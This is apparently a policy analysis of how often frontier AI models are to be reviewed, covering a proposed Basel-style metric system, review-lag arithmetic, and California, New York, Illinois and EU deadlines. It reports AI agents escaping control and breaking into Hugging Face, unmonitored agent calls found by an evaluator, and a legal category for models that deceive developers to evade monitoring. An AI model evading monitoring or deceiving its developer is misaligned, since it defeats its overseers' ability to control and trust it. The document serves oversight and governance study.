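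Banks and their advisers complain about the burden of this uniformity. PwC's *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025) criticises examiners for demanding changes to default settings or governance frameworks when the underlying controls already work. It also objects that examiners can in effect write rules through their findings, without the public process that formal rules require. PwC advises banks, so its sympathy is unsurprising. Rezende and Wu found that more frequent examinations raised profits at small banks, which suggests that examinations can pay for themselves. But at an AI developer, taking safety staff away from a dangerous model to reformat a document would be a real loss, particularly when so few people are qualified to do safety work.

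### Mehta's proposal to adapt Basel III

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts bank rules into a system for frontier AI. The system covers only the models that developers use internally, which are often their most capable and among the least regulated. Its template is Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the 2008 financial crisis. These standards require a bank with riskier assets to have more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with risks that build up across many banks. An equivalent in AI would be one trick that defeats several companies' safeguards.

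The first layer handles warnings. Developers' own testers, outside researchers and government evaluators send reports in a standard format to a government coordinator. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and passes each to a working group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group has agreed in advance on responses, such as isolating a network. Mehta wants to keep findings from going to people who don't act on them, which is roughly what happened to the early alerts before the Hugging Face break-in.

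The second layer uses three metrics to decide how strict the controls on each model should be.

| Metric | What it estimates | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) | How much damage a misaligned model could do | Effective training compute × autonomy × reach; autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the industry's leaders |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) | How thoroughly experts have attacked the model | Hours of testing × the tester's independence × the tester's level of access |
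| Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) | How consistently the model behaves safely under pressure | Consistency on a standing set of tests, from 0 to 1 |

Mehta illustrates them with an invented Model X, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach. Its ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the coordinator uses the top of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10^25 and puts Model X in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25, so a developer that reveals less faces tighter controls.

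Testers have spent 1,680 hours attacking Model X, which count as 588 hours after weighting for the testers' independence and access. The company's own team did 1,200 of those hours and has a weight of 0.3 for independence. A government institute has full weight for independence but only 0.4 for its limited access. The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours. The model's robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. Model X therefore loses its ability to write to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, and the developer may not give it more users or tools.

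Faster scaling tightens these controls partly because a model trained with more compute has a higher ECAR, which can move it into a stricter tier. The coordinator also tracks how fast ECAR is rising across the leading developers, along with test results and benchmark trends. It can raise the requirements for all of them when progress speeds up and relax them when progress slows. These changes are not automatic responses to the index, and the coordinator must explain its decision publicly. If a model crosses a preset danger threshold, however, controls tighten immediately.

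The relative scale for autonomy could undermine this. If the industry's most autonomous system becomes twice as autonomous on Mehta's scale while Model X stays the same, Model X's score falls from 0.70 to 0.35 and its ECAR halves, although it is as dangerous as before. If all models become more autonomous together, their scores don't change. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry, but an absolute scale would be safer for deciding what a model may do.

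Nagaraj and Lee raise a deeper difficulty by arguing that AI agents have no equivalent of capital. A bank can cover a financial loss with other money, but nobody can undo the leak of a stolen dataset, and there is no agreed way to weigh a data leak against a failed payment. They conclude that only prevention works for irreversible harm. This objection applies only partly to Mehta's buffers, because they lead to restrictions on the model such as network isolation, which does prevent some harm. Extra testing hours, however, cannot offset harm that has already happened.

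Mehta acknowledges that the system could fail in seven ways. Companies could capture the regulator, or a government could use the reports to spy on or coerce companies. Compliance costs could favor large companies, some countries could undercut the rest, and strict rules could slow useful research or push it underground. Developers might also hurry to cross a threshold before the controls tighten.

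The seventh danger, which Mehta considers the most important structurally, is that developers manipulate the metrics. Banks did something similar by choosing favorable assumptions for their own risk models. Basel's response included a floor that stops a bank's own models from reducing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes that developers publish both their own ECAR and one calculated from standard tables, so that outsiders can see the difference.

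No developer or government has tried the system, and the paper contains no experiments. The thresholds and access weights are placeholders. Nobody yet collects the data needed to spot risks building up across companies, and the American agencies that Mehta proposes as hosts have no power to demand the reports. Mehta also acknowledges that the metrics could give false assurance by resembling bank regulation without the conditions that make it work, and suggests exercises to test whether they do. The proposal calls for mandatory audit cycles but does not specify their length.

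### Six models in one year

A hypothetical developer puts new models into internal use on days 0, 70, 140, 210, 280 and 350. Each report covers the models in use 30 days before it appears, the longest lag Anthropic's policy allows. The table shows the time between a model's first internal use and the first analysis that covers it.

| Schedule | Average wait (days) | Longest wait (days) |
|---|---|---|
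| Yearly reports, on days 365 and 730 | 251 | 380 |
| Six-monthly reports, on days 180, 360 and 540 | 125 | 190 |
| Quarterly reports, every 90 days | 80 | 110 |
| An analysis due 30 days after each deployment | 30 | 30 |

Models that arrive just too late for a report wait the longest. The model from day 350 misses the coverage date of the first yearly report by 15 days, so it waits more than a year for the next one. If the developer keeps up its pace, five newer models will be in use by then.

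The buffer formula sets a limit on these waits. With a fourfold buffer and a doubling time of 122 days, the developer has 244 days between the alert level and the dangerous level, and needs 60 of them to put safeguards in place. If a model crosses the alert level on its first day of internal use, the analysis has to be ready within 184 days. Yearly reports miss this limit even on average. Six-monthly reports miss it by six days in the worst case, and quarterly reports meet it comfortably. With a doubling time of 89 days, the limit falls to 118 days, which quarterly reports only just meet.

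The 30-day analysis would come much sooner than a six-monthly report, but the developer would normally write it. An outside reviewer starts later and has to learn the systems first. METR's review of Anthropic's August report came 83 days after the report. If outsiders always needed that long, they would confirm or reject the analysis of each model 113 days after its deployment under the 30-day rule, and 208 days after it on average under six-monthly reports. A schedule should therefore set separate deadlines for the first analysis and the first independent check.

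Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two similar figures for every new generation of models: how long it took to build and how long it took to check. An independent team would define the review in advance, so that nobody could declare it finished early. The figures are meant to reveal "review debt", which builds up when a company moves on to the next generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last. They don't measure safety, because the length of a review doesn't show how good it was.

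Suppose a single outside team reviews the six models one at a time, starting the first on day 0 and spending 83 days on each. A new model arrives every 70 days, so the backlog grows by 13 days with each one. The team finishes the first review 83 days after that model arrives, but finishes the sixth 148 days after its model arrives. Adding a second team would keep every wait at 83 days. Otherwise, the developer could slow its deployments, or the reviewers could skip some models.

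### A combined schedule

A combination of the two models would use triggers for speed, a fixed maximum interval in case the triggers fail, and a slower outside review of the process. For the six-model developer it could look like this:

- **Before first internal use:** a quick check of the model and its safeguards.
- **Within 30 days of first internal use:** the developer's full analysis, or a short dated explanation of why an earlier analysis still applies.
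- **Every 90 days at most:** a report on every model in use, including those for which the developer saw no need for an update.
- **Every year:** an outside review of whether the developer tested, reported and responded as it promised.

The check before first use is necessary because an analysis due after 30 days can't prevent irreversible harm on day 3. The company review can be yearly because a company's habits change more slowly than its models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related case for regulating frontier companies instead of individual models. This regulation would cover the companies' internal models, research practices and processes.

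Supervision of the largest banks follows a similar pattern, with resident examiners and yearly ratings. Some proposals for frontier AI call for more frequent reviews. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend continuous assessment by outsiders working inside the company, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They accept periodic reviews with event-triggered follow-up only as an interim measure. They found that earlier papers by Brundage and colleagues, Werbach and Conti-Brown, and Wills drew on industries with onsite reviews but did not explain what embedded assessments of frontier AI should involve.

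Continuous assessment is better wherever enough evaluators are available, because it makes the independent check nearly as fast as the developer's own. A yearly reviewer has to rely on samples, and so is much better at detecting repeated failures than a single one. If one of the six analyses was badly done and the reviewer repeats two at random, the chance of finding it is about 33%. If three were badly done, the chance of finding at least one is 80%.

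Two pilots give some idea of the staff time and money that six reviews a year would take. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found that some of the agents' calls were not being monitored. Six reviews of that size would take 18 weeks of one person's time a year. The investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident was much larger. METR and Redwood Research had planned two days on site but needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits. Six investigations of that size would cost about $2.4 million in computing alone. A frontier developer could afford that, but the evaluators would struggle to find enough staff.

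The combined schedule keeps costs down by sending outsiders first to the models and decisions that matter most. The quarterly reports can also reuse the 30-day analyses. If staff spend more time writing reports than testing models, the developer should shorten the reports before it lengthens the interval.

### When the developer disputes a trigger

Suppose the developer decides that the model from day 210 is not significantly more dangerous than the previous one and publishes nothing, though some of its staff disagree. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the 30-day deadline would never apply, because it depends on the company's own conclusion.

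The combined schedule avoids most of this argument because the deadline is counted from the first day of internal use, which the company's access logs record. The developer can still conclude that the model adds little risk, but it has to give its reasons by day 240. To avoid disputes over what counts as internal use, the rule could cover any model that can use tools.

Some triggers will always need judgment. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that rules only move discretion to whoever defines, measures and verifies the trigger. They would have an outside supervisor verify it, keep the raw logs, record the reasons for each decision and publish any override. The developer would then have to persuade the supervisor that the trigger hadn't been met.

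The schedule also needs a rule for what happens during the argument. Mehta's rule for Model X, to use the cautious end of the range until better evidence arrives, is a sensible default. Under it, METR's figure of 1.97 for the acceleration at Anthropic would count as meeting the threshold of 2 unless its margin of error was smaller than 0.03, which seems very unlikely. The company would have to publish an analysis it might consider unnecessary, but it wouldn't have to stop development.

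If the developer wrongly persuades others that a trigger has not been met, the fixed interval limits the delay. The model from day 210 appears in a quarterly report on day 270, a delay of 60 days. With six-monthly reports, the delay is 150 days. For the model from day 350, the delay would be 100 days under the quarterly rule and 380 under the yearly one, so a yearly backstop gives a developer much more to gain from denying that a trigger has been met.

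Fear of liability can also give a company a reason not to look for problems, according to Reed and colleagues, because careful monitoring produces evidence that the company knew about them. A backstop only partly removes this incentive. A developer could likewise avoid a trigger by never running the test that would set it off. The 90-day report should therefore list the tests the developer skipped as well as those the model passed, and the yearly reviewer should be free to run some of the skipped tests.

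## Review dates set by laws and codes

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have begun to set some of the review dates that frontier developers used to choose alone. Nearly all of these dates apply to documents. None of the state laws sets an interval for capability evaluations, so a company could file every document on time and still go more than 133 days, the limit in the worked example, without testing its models.

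The three state laws use almost the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that has trained or started training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most deadlines apply only to large developers, but smaller ones have to publish basic facts about each release and report serious incidents. The laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

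### California's replaceable deadline

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so any dates in the framework become legally binding. If a developer commits in its framework to testing each new model within 30 days of first internal use but takes 40, it has broken the law.

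The developer must review its framework at least once a year. It can rewrite the framework, including this promise, at any time without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024, and this law would have allowed that change.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing all this information is enough. The developer can publish the report alongside the model, so outsiders may get no time to object before release. The developer also defines what counts as "substantially modified" and must explain in its framework how it decides this.

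The shortest interval for regular reports to the state applies to models that staff use inside the company. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The developer can choose the other schedule without the office's consent, but must inform the office of it in writing.

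California's three-month schedule is therefore a default rather than one imposed from outside, since a developer can replace it with any schedule that is "reasonable". A company that publishes risk reports every six months could tell the office that it will send its summaries on the same dates. If capability doubles every 122 days, it could then grow by a factor of 2.8 between summaries instead of 1.7. The state could argue that six months is unreasonable at that speed, but to argue this well it would need to know the developer's safety buffer and response time, which the law does not require the summary to include.

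The option has sensible uses. A developer that finishes training runs in February, May and October could time its summaries to follow them, and one with a very capable new model could report monthly. The law would have kept this flexibility if it had allowed any schedule with gaps of no more than three months.

SB 53 also leaves a gap by requiring summaries of "any assessment" of risk from internal use without saying how many assessments a developer has to make. A developer that made none during a quarter could argue that it had nothing to summarise. Its framework has to describe how it assesses these risks, so the actual frequency is more likely to be found there. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so the public can't check them.

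### The EU's Code of Practice and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, whatever the company's revenue. The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act sets no schedule for repeating the evaluations.

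The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets the review dates. Signing the Code is voluntary, so a developer can avoid these dates by staying out or leaving, but it can't change them. A signatory can use its compliance with the Code to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A company that doesn't sign, as Meta decided in 2025, has the same duties under the Act and must show that it meets them some other way.

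A signatory to the Code does a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the European market, and reports the results to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report. Between full assessments, it runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the tools a model can use. The Code therefore allows every kind of trigger discussed earlier and lets the company choose the values.

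If something undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks, the company has to reassess them and update the Model Report. That could be a serious incident, further training, or a new connection to other software. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with three exceptions, which OpenAI summarises in its Frontier Governance Framework:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
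- The company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code, which compares it with a model that has already been through the process.

The exception for a planned release spares developers from updating a report that a newer one would soon replace, but it depends on a plan, which can change. Suppose a developer skips the update on day 180 because it expects to release a better model 25 days later, and the release slips by two months. The old report would be 265 days old when the new one appeared. A stricter rule would require the update as soon as the month had passed without a release.

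The six-month rule will seldom be what triggers a review at a developer that releases models quickly, because each new model needs its own assessment. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and gave GPT-5.6 Sol to its first outside users in June. The rule matters more when a developer pauses releases but keeps adding tools to its best model. It does little for a model that only staff use, because the Code's reporting dates depend on the model being placed on the market.

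Signatories also assess the framework at least every 12 months, but another rule can force an earlier revision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the Code's requirement that a company grade each systemic risk in measurable tiers, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for cyberattacks. The highest is for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. If a model such as Astra reached that tier, the company would have to add a fourth.

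### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

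The amendment brought the law close to California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical. Large developers must review their frameworks yearly, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days. Every two years, they must also file a statement naming their main owners and contacts. These documents go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank regulator.

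New York's deadline for summaries of internal-use risk is also three months. Morrison Foerster mentions no alternative schedule, but it also doesn't list the lack of one as a difference from California, so a developer would need to check the statute to know whether the three months is fixed. The new office has broad power to make rules and may require further reports, so it can add dates without waiting for the legislature.

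Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most duties begin on 1 January 2027, including the transparency reports and the summaries of internal use, while the framework and a yearly independent audit follow on 1 January 2028. Illinois will therefore receive summaries of risk assessments in 2027, before it requires the framework that governs them, although most of the companies concerned will already have one for California.

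The Illinois clause on internal-use summaries copies California's, including "another reasonable schedule", but adds "agreed upon by the Agency", referring to the state's emergency management agency. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* interprets this as requiring the agency to agree to the schedule. The wording is clumsy, and a developer could argue that the agency only has to agree to later updates. The law firm's reading seems more natural. Under it, the Illinois deadline is set from outside, because a company can move it only with the agency's consent. A developer that uses one schedule for all three states would then need Illinois to accept it.

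### What the Illinois audit has to cover

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Earlier drafts of New York's law required one, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California requires developers to describe how they use third parties, but not to hire any.

From 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later, it has to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the act that covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, redactions and false statements. The audit report has to include:

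- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority
- the methods, the kinds of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest
- the lead auditor's signature

This is a compliance review. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

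Incident reporting is in a different section of the act, so the required audit doesn't directly cover whether the developer reported incidents on time. The audit does cover the developer's framework, which has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. An auditor could ask for the incident log on that basis and compare it with the reports the state received.

The act sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit or delivering the report. The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, but a company that hired its first auditor in December 2028 might publish nothing until the middle of 2029. If "annually" means once in each calendar year, it could also hire one auditor in January and the next in December of the following year, 23 months apart. A developer that wants to follow the spirit of the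 rule could fix the period each audit covers, such as January to December, and agree on a delivery date in the contract.

An auditor would also have little to examine under Illinois law early in 2028, since the framework duty starts on the same day. The auditor could look at the company's Californian framework for comparison, but there won't be a full year of evidence under the Illinois rules until 2029.

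### Deadlines after an incident

The state laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- theft, unauthorised access or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

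The last of these doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. The EU Code uses its own list of serious incidents, with a different deadline for each.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | The developer determines that one has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
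| Illinois | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | The developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office |

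Under the Code, the company also updates its report on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The states let developers amend their first report but don't set a deadline for a second one.

The definition of an incident can matter more than the reporting deadline. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the incident rules in the three states would not require the developer to report it, however dangerous the model. Under the Code, the theft would be a cybersecurity breach, and the developer would have to report it within five days.

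The break-in at Hugging Face shows how different reporting deadlines would have worked in practice. On 5 July 2026, OpenAI's responders found a serious compromise during a cyber evaluation. If that had counted as a reportable incident, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 8 July, three days before agents began breaking into Hugging Face. California's 15-day rule would have allowed until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. But it is doubtful that the compromise met California's definition of a reportable incident on 5 July. Nobody had been hurt, and the state would have had to show that the agents deceived the company and that this revealed a higher catastrophic risk.

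A company can postpone "discovering" an incident by continuing to investigate. The wording in New York and Illinois helps prevent this delay, because facts that support a reasonable belief may be in the company's logs on the first day. A developer that works in all of these places will find it simplest to send everybody the same short report within 48 hours, which meets every deadline except the 24-hour one.

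### One calendar for a developer covered by every rule

Suppose the example of Heron, the invented model from the first section, takes place in 2027. Its developer has more than $500 million in revenue, operates in all three states and has signed the EU Code. The developer uses calendar quarters for its summaries and finished its last framework review in December 2026.

| Date | What is due | Under which rules |
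|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Ownership and contact statements on file | New York, Illinois |
| 31 March | Summary of risk from internal use | All three states |
| April: staff start using Heron | No filing; an assessment if the framework promises one | California, New York |
| 30 June | Summary of risk from internal use, the first that can cover Heron | All three states |
| July: Heron's release | Transparency report; Model Report | All three states; EU |
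| September: web search and longer memory | Decision on whether this is a substantial modification; lighter evaluation and perhaps a new Model Report | All three states; EU |
| 30 September | Summary of risk from internal use | All three states |
| October: a new way around Heron's refusals | Check of whether the reasons for accepting the risk still hold | EU |
| December | Yearly framework review; summary of risk from internal use | California, New York and EU; all three states |
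| 1 January 2028 | Framework and audit duties begin; renewed ownership statement | Illinois |
| January 2028 | Six-month update of Heron's Model Report, unless an exception applies or the developer updated it in September | EU |
| During 2028 | First independent audit; summary published within 30 days of receipt | Illinois |

The developer must file twelve internal-use summaries a year, but these can be the same four documents sent to three offices. One system card can serve as the transparency report in every state and provide much of the EU Model Report. The developer should write the card to the strictest format, which includes the machine-readable summaries that only Illinois requires.

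Some test results can also be reused. Heron's capability evaluations from April may still be useful in July if the company hasn't trained the model further or given it new tools. The safeguard tests have to be new, because monitoring of employees is weak evidence of whether the public version refuses dangerous requests. Evidence collected only for California would not be enough for the EU assessment, which also covers a risk the states leave out, harmful manipulation, such as using a model to influence an election.

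The yearly duties fit together well if the developer finishes its audit before reviewing its framework. An Illinois audit that ends in October leaves time to publish the summary in November and use the recommendations in the December framework review. A developer that reviewed its framework in December and received the audit in February would have to reopen the framework or wait ten months to correct it. The test records and decision logs used in the audit would also help with the EU framework assessment, which likewise covers cases where the company failed to follow its own framework.

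The legal calendar falls furthest short of the previous section's combined schedule in April. The state frameworks must describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but no law requires a report within 30 days of first use. If staff start using Heron on 1 April, the state learns about its risks 90 days later at the earliest. If the developer had chosen six-month summaries in March and September, and the states had accepted them, the delay would be about 180 days.

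### How OpenAI turns the duties into practice

OpenAI keeps its legal commitments in the Frontier Governance Framework, and commitments that may go further in its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI designates the Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so California law requires the company to meet the dates in it. The evaluation triggers in the Preparedness Framework don't become legal duties in the same way unless OpenAI repeats them in the Governance Framework.

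OpenAI uses the same document to record a risk assessment for both the EU and California, calling it a Model Report in the EU and a transparency report in California. The company completes a framework assessment at least every 12 months, counted from the effective dates of the two sets of rules, and publishes changes and the reasons for them within 30 days. It presents material updates to a board committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the EU Code.

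OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in places. OpenAI says that once every six months it will "determine whether to update" the Model Report for its most capable models, while the Code requires an update unless a listed exception applies. The result should be the same if OpenAI applies only those exceptions. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" conduct lighter evaluations, for instance when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that the risk has changed. It gives no maximum interval or amount of compute, so a reader can't tell from the framework when the next evaluation is due.

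The framework also doesn't say how often OpenAI sends California its summaries of internal-use risk. The company may follow the three-month default or have chosen another schedule. The law gives outsiders no way to find out, because the developer notifies the office of any different schedule and the summaries are confidential. OpenAI could publish the interval in one sentence without revealing anything sensitive.

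The framework's more useful requirement is to document why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would stop holding. Writing the conditions precisely, for example "no customer can run the model with more than 10 million tokens per task", turns a general justification into a list of triggers. OpenAI also treats the result of a single capability test as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, which is a good reason to test again when better tools or prompts become available.

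OpenAI's framework names only California and the EU. New York requires the same contents as California, so OpenAI should be able to adapt the framework for January 2027 without new research. Preparing for Illinois will take more work, because an auditor has to be able to check each promise against records, which isn't possible with phrases such as "from time to time".

### Why three, six or twelve months

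The legislators gave almost no explanation for the intervals. SB 53's sixteen opening findings call for "timely and accurate information" and say that prompt incident reports help the government respond to emerging dangers, but none explains why a summary is due every three months or a framework review every twelve. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly says that incident reports are meant to help the government monitor effectively if dangerous capabilities emerge. That explains the wish for speed, but not why New York chose 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. The figure was at least familiar, since New York's financial regulator already gives banks 72 hours to report a cybersecurity incident.

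The drafting record mostly covers questions other than review dates. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) traces the bill to the governor's veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, after which he asked a working group for a new approach. In New York, negotiators cut the proposed fines and removed the audit but kept the 72-hour deadline.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), an earlier Senate bill introduced in February, has the same name as the final law. The bill's synopsis listed frameworks and incident reports but no audit. A House bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, did include third-party audits. In remarks reported by the Illinois Senate Democrats when the final law passed, its sponsor spoke of acting "before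 a preventable catastrophe occurs" but did not explain why once a year was often enough.

Copying probably explains much of the agreement between the states. Illinois repeated whole sentences of SB 53, including the three-month clause, and Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two. The similarity makes compliance easier, but the three laws are not independent judgments that the interval is right. The EU Code likewise sets its six-month period without deriving it from a rate of progress.

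Some of the unexplained intervals fit the buffer formula better than others. Three months is more than a month shorter than the 133-day limit, although the summary is useful only if it contains recent test results. Six months exceeds the limit by about 50 days. A yearly review is reasonable for a framework's procedures, but the framework also contains the danger thresholds, and capability can grow eightfold in a year if it doubles every 122 days.

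The laws provide for some reconsideration of their terms, but mostly of provisions other than the intervals. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the companies covered, but it isn't required to consider the intervals. The Illinois agency may recommend any change to the act, but its first report isn't due until January 2029, two years after the act takes effect. At the same doubling time, capability would grow about 60-fold in those two years.

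### Federal law and pre-emption

A federal law could replace much of this calendar. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and the California office may accept compliance with a suitable federal rule in place of the state's incident reports. Illinois is stricter and accepts a federal substitute only if it includes independent audits at least equivalent to the state's own. Another Illinois bill would have let developers meet some of its requirements by agreeing to the EU's safety rules. The enacted law accepts only federal rules, so companies can't combine the Illinois and EU calendars that way.

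President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI laws, but the order doesn't itself pre-empt them, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Any challenge to those laws would need further action by an agency or a court. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. The federal bill that Amodei proposed in November would cover testing and auditing, but a proposal doesn't change any deadlines. A developer should keep to the state dates until Congress pre-empts them or a court suspends them. It should keep the underlying test records even then, since a federal regulator would probably ask for the same evidence.

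## Enforcing a schedule set from outside

A developer can miss a review date set by a law or regulator, submit an empty report on time, or deny the reviewer access to the evidence. These failures need different remedies, and a fine suits only some of them.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late report | A quarterly risk report is three weeks overdue | A fine that grows each day, then a freeze on new models |
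| Thin report | The report arrives on time but leaves out the newest model | Power to reject the report and order specific tests |
| Refused access | The reviewer asks for incident logs and gets published blog posts | A legal right to documents, systems and staff, with a penalty for withholding them |
| Disputed trigger | The developer says a new model is not significantly more dangerous | An outside body decides, and the cautious reading applies until it does |
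| Friendly reviewer | The reviewer hopes the developer will hire it again | Somebody else chooses the reviewer and controls the fee |
| Moved date | The developer switches from three months to six | No change without outside consent |

Publicity alone is a weak remedy for a poorly supported report. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR also thought the argument overlooked ways AI research could speed up substantially. It could publish these criticisms but could not return the report for revision.

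### What a missed date costs

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include not publishing or filing a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the developer's own framework. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois modelled its law on these two, so its fines are probably on a similar scale.

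The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In May 2026, Anthropic put its revenue at a yearly rate of more than $47 billion. At that rate, California's maximum penalty equals about 11 minutes of revenue, New York's higher maximum about half an hour, and the European maximum about 11 days. The 11-day figure is an overestimate for a fast-growing company, because the Act uses the previous year's turnover. If revenue has grown fivefold since then, 3% of the old figure is about two days of current revenue.

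Revenue is only a rough guide to whether a fine will deter a company, because the company will compare the likely fine with what it gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a developer could skip a 20-day evaluation, release a model early and make an extra $100 million in profit, with a 50% chance that the state finds out. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $500,000. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the violation unprofitable. But if the developer only saves a few weeks of staff time by filing a summary late, $1 million may be enough, especially since a lawsuit would also embarrass the company. The state fines are therefore better suited to enforcing paperwork than to stopping a company from rushing a release.

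The number of violations can matter as much as the maximum penalty for each. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed on 16 November, asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be about $400,000. If it instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, the total could reach billions of dollars.

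In addition to fines, California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could include review dates, which OpenAI could not change without going back to the court. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

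The suit is for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims that existed long before SB 53. A developer can therefore be sued over poor testing even if it has filed every document on time. But such a suit is a slow way to enforce a three-month deadline, since it began four months after the break-in.

### When a developer withholds information

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also gives an example of how a developer might refuse access. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. In a statement quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will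 continue to.

The European Commission has been able to use more direct powers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can ask a provider for documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% for refusing access or supplying incomplete or misleading information, without first proving that the model is dangerous.

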